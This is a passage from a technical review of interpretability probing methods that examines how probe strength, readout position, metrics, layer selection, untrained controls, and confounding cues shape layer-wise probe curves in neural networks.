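Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Those who prefer simple probes, including Alain and Bengio, want to know what is easy to extract. Hewitt and Liang give the main reason for caution about larger probes, which is that if a layer preserves its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so its success is weak evidence about the layer. Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the strongest probe, reply that it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has learned it.

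Simple probes can also miss information. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a nonlinear probe reached 92.3% at finding the head of each word, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about syntax is not available to a bilinear function. Linear probes can also fit accidental patterns, and very weak penalties don't prevent this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that unpenalised linear probes amplify directions that barely vary but happen to correlate with the target.

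A stronger probe tends to flatten the curve because it can compute some of what later layers compute. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, the gap between ELMo's two contextual layers in finding syntactic heads was 5.2 points with a bilinear probe and 3.0 with a nonlinear one. For parts of speech, the gaps were 0.6 and 0.3 points. A perfect probe on all positions together would give a curve that never rises, by the data processing inequality.

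*Pareto Probing* (2020) fits probes of many sizes and reports the best accuracy at each level of complexity. For a claim about layers, this is better than using one probe because it shows whether the location of a gain depends on probe size. Sometimes probe size matters little, and *Refit the Probe* found that a nonlinear probe scored at most 0.75 points higher than a linear one at its key layers. If a gain appears only with simple probes, the layer probably changed the form of information that was already there.

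### Which position, and which component

Changing which vector a probe reads can move the peak of its score from the early layers to the late layers. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 617 probe curves from 25 text models. Some probes read the average over all tokens, and others read the *class token*, an extra position whose vector represents the whole text. The peak fell in the first third of the network for 61.1% of the averaged curves, but in the last third for 66.8% of the class-token curves.

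This comparison partly reflects the tasks, because all the averaged curves came from classifying single texts, while the class-token curves covered four kinds of task. But the effect remains for single-text classification alone. Among these curves, by Batra and colleagues' counts, the peak was in the first third for 61% of the averaged curves and 23% of the rest.

The class token starts as the same vector for every input, which helps explain the difference. A probe on it at layer 0 can do no better than guess, so its score must rise for any property that later becomes readable, even one as simple as the identity of the first word. An average over all tokens includes every word from layer 0. A researcher who plots both readouts can see how much of a rise comes from information arriving at the probed position.

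In a language model, the choice of token can affect a probe's accuracy more than the choice of layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict the next move of two models navigating mazes from states in their written reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. But at every layer, it was 0.12 to 0.16 higher on tokens whose states pointed strongly towards words for directions than on random tokens. In the other model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the difference reached 0.25.

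The probe's accuracy also depends on which component of the layer it reads. In language models, Odonnat and colleagues compared probing the final residual stream with probing two components at 60% of the depth. Probing the residual stream there improved accuracy by about 0.5 points on average, and probing the output of the second normalisation step improved it by 2.4. That step rescales the residual stream just before the feed-forward sub-layer, so part of its advantage may come from scale. Odonnat and colleagues standardised the states of their vision models but don't describe doing so for language models.

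The feed-forward activations that usually worked best in the vision models have more dimensions than the residual stream (3,072 rather than 768 in a base-size Vision Transformer), so a linear probe has more inputs to use. Reducing both to the same number of dimensions would show how much of the advantage comes from this difference.

Even the choice of test images can change which layer scores best. When Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer was earlier when the corruption was worse. *Layer by layer, module by module*, a related study of Vision Transformers, found that the best component to probe also depends on the images. The feed-forward activation worked best when the images differed strongly from the model's training data, and the normalised output of attention did when they differed little. The peak layer therefore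 depends on the model, the readout and the test set together, so it is weak evidence about where the model computes something.

### The limits of the metric

The choice of metric can also change the shape of a curve. Suppose a quantity has ten digits and a probe predicts each one separately, with accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% at four successive layers. If errors are independent, the probe gets all ten digits right in 11%, 35%, 60% and 90% of examples. Per-digit accuracy rises gradually, but the all-digits score makes it look as if the model suddenly completes a calculation. Scores that require a whole parse or sum to be correct exaggerate rises in this way, and plotting the accuracy of each part shows the more gradual change.

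Accuracy can also stay flat near its floor while the probe improves. If 90% of examples belong to one of two classes, a probe that always predicts that class is right 90% of the time. An early layer might let the probe raise the probability it assigns to the rarer class from 10% to 40% on some of that class's examples, but its predictions would not change until that probability passed 50%. The property would then seem to appear in a later layer than it did. Near 100%, accuracy can level off while the property is still becoming easier to read. A score based on predicted probabilities, such as usable information, reflects the improvement in both cases.

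### Random variation and the choice of layer

Small differences between layers can come from chance. Voita and Titov trained the same probe with several random seeds, and the order of two ELMo layers changed. Accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2 with one seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The online code ranked the layers the same way with every seed. By contrast, Dimofte and colleagues found a gap of about 0.017 between layers 15 and 17 of GPT-OSS-20B, more than three times the standard deviation across seeds.

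Repeating a probe with different random seeds captures only part of the uncertainty in its score. A linear probe trained to its exact minimum gives the same result with every seed but would give a different one with other training examples. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* notes that its own intervals do not cover the variation between patients. Resampling whole sentences, images or patients and recalculating the difference between two layers each time is a better test of whether the difference is real than varying the seed.

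Choosing the best layer on the test set makes chance variation look like a peak. Suppose 12 layers are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point. Some earlier layer will beat the last one 11 times out of 12, and the highest score will be about 1.6 points too high on average. This bias is smaller when the scores of neighbouring layers are correlated, as they usually are, and larger when the search also covers components and positions. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that the bias grows with the number of options and is worst with a few hundred examples.

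The remedy is to choose the layer on data separate from the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared all 32 layers by cross-validation within the training set, so its choice could not bias the test scores. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that such precautions changed the scores by only 0.005 and 0.026 in two language models. But the search it describes varied the number of dimensions the probe used, not the layer, so the result does not show that choosing a layer on the test set is harmless.

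*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested the choice of layer in models of the brain's electrical activity. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine combinations, an intermediate layer beat the output only when the layer was chosen on test data. In 11 others, the intermediate layer kept its advantage. The largest of these advantages, 0.202, was in a model whose curve looked much the same with random weights, so training cannot explain it.

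## Rising curves from mixing, correlated cues and averaging over inputs

A probe curve can also rise because the states really change, but without building the property step by step. Attention may mix information across positions, or copy a finished result to the position the probe reads. The states may come to encode something else that correlates with the property. Averaging over inputs can also produce a smooth curve when each input changed abruptly, at different layers.

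### Mixing between positions

Suppose n positions hold independent numbers x₁, …, xₙ with the same variance, and the target is their mean, m. Each layer moves every position a fraction a of the way towards the mean:

hᵢ(l) = (1 − a) hᵢ(l−1) + a·m

The mean of the states stays at m, so each layer repeats the same operation. After l layers,

hᵢ(l) = m + (1 − a)^l (xᵢ − m)

For a probe that predicts m from one position, the second term is noise, and it shrinks at every layer. If each number has variance σ², then m has variance σ²/n, the difference xᵢ − m has variance σ²(n − 1)/n, and the two are uncorrelated. The best linear probe therefore scores

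R² = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − a)^(2l))

The table shows the result for n = 65 and a = 0.5, along with the scores of two other linear probes.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, read from one position | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mean, read from the average of all positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A position's own number, read from that position | 1 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

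Every layer here does the same thing, and nothing was learned. The first row still looks as if the layers gradually build a non-local quantity, with global information replacing local information.

A transformer could produce this curve with one simple attention head per layer. If the head attends equally to all positions and adds the average of their states to each state, the state after l layers is (xᵢ − m) + 2^l·m. Each state's difference from the mean stays the same, while the mean doubles at every layer. An unpenalised linear probe is unaffected by overall scale, so its scores are exactly those in the first row.

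In this example, a probe that reads layers 0 and 1 together recovers the mean exactly, as 2hᵢ(1) − hᵢ(0), so no later layer adds information about it. Yet the local gain is largest at layers 3 and 4, at 0.30 each. Conditioning on all earlier layers is a useful check for mixing because it would correctly assign the whole gain to layer 1.

How much real transformers mix their positions has to be measured. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the attention map as a mixing matrix that makes token states more similar when applied repeatedly, though residual connections and normalisation can slow this. In the random transformers studied in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025), the covariance between different tokens' final states was 0.002 with two layers and 0.054 with 32.

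Trained models seem to mix tokens less than uniform attention would. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) found that learned attention raised the similarity between tokens only slightly on average, and that replacing it with uniform attention made the increase much larger in most of the models. This makes wholesale mixing a less likely explanation for a rising curve from a trained model, but does not rule mixing out. A probe may need only one direction, and mixing along one direction out of thousands would hardly change the overall similarity.

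### Moving a result and computing it

A rise in the probe score at one position may mean only that attention moved a value there from another position. *Sightline* (2026) points out that the state-space layers in some hybrid models can also do this.

Researchers can separate the arrival of information at a position from computation there by blocking the flow of information between positions. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, did this for sums such as A + B + C in the 32-layer language model Llama-3-8B. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over other problems that had the same token in the same place. This average keeps the general processing of the token but carries no information about the other numbers in the problem. They then let the last token attend to the others for only two layers, and after that only to itself and the marker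 that opens the text.

The restricted model still answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right, but performance collapsed when the researchers extended the waiting period by one layer. In the restricted model, a probe on the last token could begin to read the number A at the two transfer layers only because A had arrived there. Any later rise in the probe's score for the sum would have to come from processing at the last token itself.

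Mamidanna and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on two-step factual questions. In that work, models computed the first answer in early layers and passed it to the final positions in the middle layers. A probe on the last position would score higher in those middle layers, even though the answer had already been computed.

For sums of three numbers, Mamidanna and colleagues found no need for such a partial result at an earlier token. Their experiment shows that one route is sufficient, but not whether the full model also uses others. The route worked less well for some operations. For multiplying two numbers, the restricted Llama-3-8B kept 71% of the full model's correct answers, and the restricted Llama-3.1-8B kept 50%.

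An attention head can also move information and compute with it in the same operation. If the states encode numbers linearly, a head that attends equally to two positions outputs half the sum of the two numbers. But computing the XOR of two bits still requires a nonlinear step afterwards.

### A vision transformer probed for boundaries and distance

Sanghavi's study of a Vision Transformer combines probe curves with an untrained control and two interventions. The network learned to sort photographs into about 21,000 classes, without labels for boundaries or distances. For the boundary task, a patch is positive if any of its 256 pixels lies on an outline that most human annotators agreed on, and 34% of the test patches are positive. The distance task uses photographs of indoor scenes, and each patch's label is the average distance to the surfaces in it. Sanghavi fitted the distance probes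 on 675 images and tested them on 654.

The boundary score is *average precision*, which measures how well the probe ranks boundary patches above the others. A random ranking would score about 0.34 here, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The distance score is the mean absolute error, so lower is better. The table gives the linear probes' results at the layers the paper lists.

| Layer | Boundary score, trained | Boundary score, untrained | Distance error, trained | Distance error, untrained |
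|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 m | 1.195 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.076 m | – |
| 4 | – | – | 0.887 m | 1.112 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.111 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m | 1.094 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.122 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m | 1.091 m |

The untrained network's boundary score rises from 0.392 at layer 0 to 0.597 at layer 3. The trained network's score rises by 0.361 over the same layers, so the untrained rise is 57% as large. Sanghavi calls the untrained curve flat at about 0.60 and concludes that the network learned to encode boundaries, but the curve is flat only from layer 3 onwards.

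One likely reason is that an edge can run from light to dark or from dark to light, so no fixed weighting of the pixels detects both. Random nonlinear features can help, as they did in Alain and Bengio's untrained network. Attention also gives each patch some information about the others.

This weakens Sanghavi's inference that, because the trained curve rises most steeply in the first few layers, most of the boundary computation happens there. Training replaces the random features rather than adding to them, so we can't conclude that it accounts for exactly the remaining 43%. The control shows that training made boundaries much easier to read in the middle layers, where the gap between the networks reaches 0.233, but the gap is only 0.024 at layer 12.

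Sanghavi's central claim, that the probe score for distance peaks two to three layers after the score for boundaries, rests on the tie between layers 5 and 8 noted earlier. The root-mean-square error is lower at layer 8, but only by 1.220 metres to 1.222. Sanghavi also says that the delay appears with a larger, nonlinear probe, but with that probe the boundary score peaked at layers 6 to 7 and the distance error was lowest at layer 6.

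The share of the total improvement reached by each layer is a better guide to timing here than the peak. The boundary probe had made 96% of its improvement by layer 3, while the distance probe had made 20% by layer 3 and 95% by layer 4. Distance may therefore become readable slightly later than boundaries. But three-quarters of the distance probe's improvement came at layer 4, which gives little support to the idea that global layout builds up slowly over several layers. The study ran only one probe for each combination of layer, probe type and network, so even this jump needs to be replicated.

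Some of the distance score depends on a patch's location in the frame, not on the image's content. Sanghavi thinks this explains why the untrained network beats a constant guess, with an error of about 1.07 metres at best. The paper describes the trained network's error as 23% lower than this baseline, but its figures give a reduction of 18%.

#### Removing the probe's direction

Sanghavi next removed from each state its component along the distance probe's weight vector w:

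h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction usually changed it by less than 1%, although at layer 0 the average change was 9%. Sanghavi calls the ablation the strongest single result and concludes that one direction holds nearly all of the distance signal.

The probe has to fail after the removal, because w·h′ = w·h − w·h = 0 and it therefore predicts its constant term, b, for every patch of every image. The same would happen with any linear probe, including one fitted to the untrained network. The error rises by an amount that depends only on how bad a guess b is. Sanghavi suggests that the signal is more spread out at layer 6, where the error rose by 49%, than at layer 5, where it rose by 162%, but a difference between the two probes' constant terms could produce the same result.

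Sanghavi also removed only a fraction α of the component and argued that the smooth rise in error was evidence against circularity. But the probe's prediction is then b + (1 − α)w·h, which changes smoothly with α whatever the network does.

Fitting a new probe after the removal would be a more informative test. If the new probe did nearly as well, other directions must have held much of the same information. *Refit the Probe* makes this objection in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

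#### Patching the probe's direction

The second intervention used 20 pairs of images with very different distances. At one layer, Sanghavi replaced the component along ŵ in the first image's states with the component from the second image, then ran the remaining layers. Sanghavi measured how far the distance probes at later layers shifted towards the second image, on a scale where the shift at the patched layer is 1. After a patch at layer 8, the shift was 0.764 one layer later and 0.181 at layer 12. After a patch at layer 1, it was 0.121 one layer later and 0.006 at layer 12.

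Sanghavi concludes that the network partly re-derives distance at each layer, because a signal that the residual stream only carried along would have kept its effect. But each layer's probe has its own weight vector and measures only the part of the change that lies along it, so the measured shift can shrink even if the change passes through the network unaltered. If two weight vectors have the same length and are 60° apart, the shift falls by half. The decline would support re-derivation only if it were steeper than the angles between the probes would produce on their own.

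Neither intervention shows that the network uses distance, because the study measures the effects of both with distance probes and does not test whether the network's own output, an image class, changed. Sanghavi acknowledges that the ablation shows that the direction matters to the probe, not that the model uses depth for classification. The evidence does support the claims that distance is decodable and becomes more decodable.

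### Untrained controls in language models

Untrained language encoders can also produce steep curves. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained recurrent networks with untrained two-layer networks with random weights. One task was to assign each word one of 1,327 grammatical tags that describe how it combines with the words around it. The tags for a sentence nearly determine its parse, so the task is strongly non-local. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

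The table shows the probe's accuracy for an untrained network and for a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Network | Data for the probe | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | All | 71.6% | 85.4% | 83.5% |
| Language model | All | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.1% |
| Untrained | 1% | 59.3% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Language model | 1% | 67.5% | 83.9% | 82.9% |

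With all the data, accuracy in the untrained network rises by 13.8 points from layer 0 to layer 1, about two-thirds of the rise in the trained language model. With 1% of the data, it rises by only 1.6 points, compared with 16.4 in the language model. For parts of speech, the untrained network's accuracy rises from 90.2% to 93.7% with all the data but falls from 79.1% to 74.5% with 1%.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data could identify the neighbouring words from an untrained network's states and memorise which tag went with which combination. To test this, they trained probes to name a word a few places away. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. This supports their explanation and suggests that the trained networks' higher tagging scores reflect something beyond a record of nearby words. Comparisons with an untrained control should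 therefore use the same amount of probe data for both networks, and preferably be repeated with several amounts.

In their untrained networks, lower layers held relatively more information about close neighbours, and upper layers more about distant words. A property that depends on distant words could therefore peak later in a recurrent network because of the architecture alone. This could also explain why Blevins and colleagues found that depth in the parse tree matched depth in the network. It may not apply to a transformer encoder, where one attention sub-layer can reach every word.

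*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the untrained control into a significance test. Its name comes from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The test fits the same probe to B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

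With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. On film reviews, probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. A non-significant result does not show that training made no difference, and BERT's advantage in sentiment grew towards the later layers. But the sentiment results do show that beating chance is very weak evidence of an effect of training.

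The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. A fully random network shows what the architecture and the input can produce without any training. A control that keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the layers shows what the trained layers add to those embeddings. The paper ran this second control on a small language model, Pythia-160M, and probed the names of places for their latitude and longitude. R² was about 0.45 at the embeddings. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38, whereas trained layers raised it slightly, so most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. The untrained curve fell with depth here but rose in Sanghavi's boundary task, so researchers need to measure it for each property.

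They also need to compare the two networks layer by layer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probed Pythia-70M for signs that it had memorised a passage. Averaged over layers, the probe effect was 0.188 in an untrained copy and 0.323 in the trained model. The untrained copy peaked at 0.327 in layer 1 and fell to −0.042 by layer 6. The trained model peaked at 0.643 in layer 4 and was still at 0.241 in layer 6. The averages therefore make the two networks look more alike than they are. An untrained network has memorised nothing, so its probes must have used some other difference between the passages.

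### Length, position and topic

When a property correlates with another cue in a dataset, a probe may read that cue instead. Its score can then rise with depth because the cue becomes easier to read, even if the network never represents the property. Common cues are input length, token position and topic.

In an extreme example, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*) probed Qwen3-14B for whether a question called for deduction, induction or abduction (choosing the best explanation). Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose steadily to 100% at layer 32 of 40. But each type of question came from its own benchmark, so a probe that recognised the benchmark by its subject matter or format would have had exactly the same curve.

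Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove the benchmark, number of answer options and response length from the states. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance, and they concluded that format accounted for the whole separation. That conclusion is too strong, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning coincide perfectly in their data. Removing one also removes the other, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. A better dataset would contain several types of reasoning within each benchmark.

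#### Comparing probes with the text itself

Usually the overlap is only partial, and researchers can measure how well the cues alone predict the feature. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and probed the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Kazei compared the probes with four classifiers that had no access to the model's states. The simplest used the words of the question, and the one with the most information also received the subject and the expected difficulty. The table shows accuracy at the probe's best layer.

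| What the probe predicts | Most common answer | Best classifier without states | Probe | Probe's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be correct | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 points |
| The same, for obscure older facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |
| Whether the event is later than the training data | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 3.0 points |
| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 points |

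The probe for correctness beats always guessing the most common answer by 12.4 points, but a classifier without access to the hidden states beats it by 10.0. Choosing the best of 29 layers also favours the probe, and Kazei warns against relying on margins of a couple of points. For events later than the training data, the year in the question largely reveals the answer.

The refusal probe's margin is about four times the standard deviation between its test folds. Its curve rises until the last layer, and these text cues do not explain all of its final score. Almost all the refusals began with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff", and Kazei found that the probe's direction at the last layer corresponded to tokens for "as". The last state determines the model's next word, so the curve may rise simply because the states come closer to that word, rather than because the model gradually decides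 to refuse.

Subtracting a fixed text baseline leaves the shape of a probe curve unchanged, so it cannot show why the curve rises. Researchers can find out why by probing for the cue at every layer to see whether its curve has the same shape, or by keeping the cue constant, for example by using only questions of the same length and difficulty.

A third approach is conditional probing with the cues as the baseline, but it can fail when the states have many more dimensions than the cues. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted whether a model would solve logic puzzles. It scored probes by the chance that a correct case ranks above an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Prompt length and the number of proof steps alone scored 0.686, and the hidden states scored 0.758. When the study combined surface features with 24,576 hidden dimensions, the surface features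 received almost no weight, and the combined probe did no better than the states alone. The study then compressed the states before adding the surface features. Against a baseline that included the model's word probabilities and six facts about each question, the states added only about 0.05.

Text cues do not explain every probe's accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a query requires and tested the probes on 220 queries with misleading wording. The probes got all three labels right for 60.45% of the queries, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for classifiers that used only the text. This supports the first claim, that the states encode more than the surface cues these classifiers used, but it does not show how the network computes that information.

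#### Position and topic

Many non-local quantities change along a sequence, so a probe can predict them partly from position. A running total of positive numbers, for example, is larger at later positions. To rule this out, *Refit the Probe* trained control probes after swapping whole label sequences between inputs. A control probe could still learn which label was common at each position, but not which label belonged to each input. On a task that required composing rearrangements of three objects, the control probes stayed near the 17.7% that position alone allows, while the real probe on a transformer reached 93.8%. On sequence parity, the control probes scored about 50% and the real probe almost 100%. Position therefore explains almost none of the success in either task.

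Where position does matter, comparing states at the same position removes its effect. With this control, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* kept an average advantage of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on the same ranking scale.

Topic is harder to separate because it is itself non-local, extending over a whole passage. In *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) studied it with a method related to probing. They recorded one reader's brain activity and trained a decoder for each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to match half a second of the recording with the model's state for the word on the screen. A match could succeed because the recording revealed either the word or the passage. To measure the passage's contribution, they replaced each prediction with one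 for another word from the same stretch of reading.

The score for distinguishing a word from others in its passage fell from 11.8 points above chance at layer 1 to 7.6 at the last layer. The part of the score that depended on the passage rose from 1.0 point at layer 0 to 7.2. The overall score stayed between about 17 and 20 points after layer 0, so it did not show these opposite trends. A probe for a property that correlates with topic could therefore improve in deeper layers because the states hold more information about the passage. Using examples from a single passage, or testing on passages with unfamiliar topics, would reduce this effect.

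### Averages over inputs

A probe curve is an average over test examples, so it can rise gradually even if no single example changes gradually. Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question about each input. It solves a quarter of the inputs at layer 2, another quarter at layer 4, another at layer 6 and the last at layer 8. The probe can only guess the answer until the network solves the input, and from then on it reads the answer perfectly. Mean accuracy is then 50% at layer 0, 62.5% at layer 2, 75% at layer 4, 87.5% at layer 6 and 100% at layer 8.

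A second network could have the same curve because the evidence about every input grows slightly stronger at each step. At layer 4, its probe would assign 75% probability to its answer on every input and be right 75% of the time. In the first network, the probe would be certain about half the inputs and guess at random on the other half. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but usable information differs, provided that the probe's confidence is accurate.

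| Layer | Accuracy in both networks | Information if inputs change abruptly | Information if all change gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 62.5% | 0.25 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 4 | 75% | 0.50 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 6 | 87.5% | 0.75 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 8 | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A more direct check is to plot, for each input, the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer at every layer. In the first network, each curve would stay near 0.5 and then jump to 1. In the second, most curves would move away from 0.5 gradually, sometimes towards the wrong answer at first.

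Curves that show only whether each answer was right or wrong are less useful. Lucky guesses would make half of the unsolved inputs look solved, and a probability that rose from 0.49 to 0.51 would look like a sudden change. Each layer also has its own probe, so an input near the boundary between the two answers can switch from one to the other because the probes differ. Fitting the probes several times on different training examples shows which jumps are stable.

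Averages can mislead in the same way when they combine different kinds of token. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) warns in its title that differences between tokens can look like specialization between layers. To control for position, it compared whitespace tokens at matched positions in mathematics problems and ordinary text. It also averaged within each sequence before averaging across sequences, so that sequences with many such tokens did not dominate.

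An average curve may not describe a typical input. Tenney and colleagues, for example, found individual sentences in which the usual order reversed. Even if a feature becomes readable abruptly in individual inputs, the model may still build it in steps, because each intermediate result could appear suddenly at its own layer. If the feature becomes readable at later layers for inputs that need more steps, that fits a step-by-step process. But such inputs are often also longer and contain rarer words, so the comparison should match them on length and vocabulary.

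## Probing for the intermediate steps of a known algorithm

A rising probe score for the final quantity fits many explanations. Researchers who know the steps of a specific algorithm can test it more strictly by calculating each intermediate result for every input and training a separate probe for each one. The algorithm implies which quantities should be readable, at which positions and in what order, and the results can contradict any of these predictions.

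### Sums and parities

Suppose eight positions hold independent numbers with the same variance, and a network adds them up in pairs. The last position holds the sum of the last two numbers after layer 1, the last four after layer 2, and all eight after layer 3. A sum of k of the numbers accounts for k/8 of the variance of the total, so a probe for the total at that position has an R² of 0.125 at layer 0, then 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

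Now suppose the items are random bits and the target is their parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd. If even one bit is missing, it is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged, so the parity of the other bits carries no information about the target. The probe stays at 50% through layer 2 and jumps to 100% at layer 3. Both networks work in the same three steps, but their curves differ because the slope reflects how well the partial results predict the target. A gradual rise is therefore no better evidence of stepwise construction than a sudden one.

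Probes for the partial results are more informative. The table compares the pairing networks with the earlier mixing network, which moves every position halfway towards the mean at each layer. The comparison holds if each new result replaces the old one.

| What the probe reads at the last position | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing: sum of all eight (R²) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
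| Mixing: sum of all eight (R²) | 0.125 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Pairing: sum of the last two (R²) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mixing: sum of the last two (R²) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Pairing: parity of all eight (accuracy) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Pairing: parity of the last two (accuracy) | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The two curves for the total have similar shapes. But the probe for the sum of the last two numbers reaches 1 only in the pairing network, because no state in the mixing network holds that sum. For parity, a probe can read the partial result two layers before the curve for the target begins to change.

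Even a perfect match would not show that the network uses the result of one step to compute the next. It might store these partial sums without using them, while attention at layer 3 adds up copies of the eight original numbers. The probes for the partial sums would still succeed.

### Rival algorithms for tracking a state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, derived predictions from several algorithms for one task and compared them with trained models. Each token in the task stands for a rearrangement of three or five objects. At every token, the model must give the order of the objects after all the rearrangements so far. Consecutive rearrangements can be grouped in any way, so for a sequence a, b, c, d, one can combine a with b and c with d, then combine the two results.

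A model could solve this in at least three ways. With sequential update, each layer applies one more rearrangement. With pairwise combination, each layer joins neighbouring blocks, so after layer l every position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements (or all of them, if there are fewer). With one-shot aggregation, a fixed number of layers computes the answer at every position, however long the sequence. The table shows how many of the first eight positions would hold their final answer.

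| Algorithm | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Pairwise combination | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| One-shot, if one layer is enough | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The accuracy of a probe for the current order, averaged over a long sequence, should therefore rise linearly, exponentially or all at once. At any single position, accuracy should jump, as it does for the parity of random bits, because every order is equally likely while even one random rearrangement is unknown. The linear and exponential curves are gradual because they average over positions.

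Li and colleagues also considered a fourth algorithm, which treats *parity* separately. Parity here is whether it takes an even or an odd number of swaps to produce an order. A model can find it in a fixed number of layers by counting the odd rearrangements and checking whether the count is odd, then work out the rest by pairwise combination. If a model does this, parity should become readable early at every position, while accuracy for the full order still rises exponentially.

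They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes on sequences of 100 rearrangements. Probe accuracy for the full order rose roughly exponentially with depth in all the models they probed. In one group of models, a linear probe could also read parity from early layers, while in the other it could do so only at the last layer or not at all. At around layer 2, probes on the first group gave the correct order a probability of about one third. This is the probability expected from parity alone, since three objects have six possible orders, three of each parity. Models that differed only in the order of their training data could end up in different groups.

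Other evidence supports the division. In a model from the first group, one early attention head attended more to odd rearrangements than to even ones at 90% of sequence lengths. In a comparable model from the second group, no head did so at more than 3% of lengths. As sequences got longer, models in the first group kept getting parity right after they had begun to get the full order wrong, while models in the second group began to fail on both at the same length. Activation patching sorted the models into the same two groups as the probes did.

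These results exclude both sequential update and one-shot aggregation of the full order. Sequential update was already unlikely because the main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers and could not process 100 rearrangements at one per layer. Pairwise combination needs only seven layers, since 2^7 is 128. For three objects, the models' success was consistent with one-shot aggregation, because a method with a fixed number of steps exists in theory, so the probes were needed to exclude it.

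Li and colleagues call their predictions "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms, and the choice of probe target is one reason. They probed for the finished order and its parity, but pairwise combination also predicts that a position late in a long sequence will hold the combined effect of the last two, four and eight rearrangements at successive layers. Any other method that doubled the length it could handle at each layer would produce the same curve for the finished order, but it need not produce those intermediate results. Attention in the second group formed a tree-like pattern, with later layers attending to positions further apart. This supports pairwise combination, although the tree also contained redundant and crossing links.

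### Hidden symbols in artificial grammars

Artificial grammars let researchers probe for partial results, because the program that generates each sentence also records the sentence's hidden symbols. Parley used a grammar with three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols at the next level, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens. Transformers learned to predict the last token of each sentence from the preceding ones.

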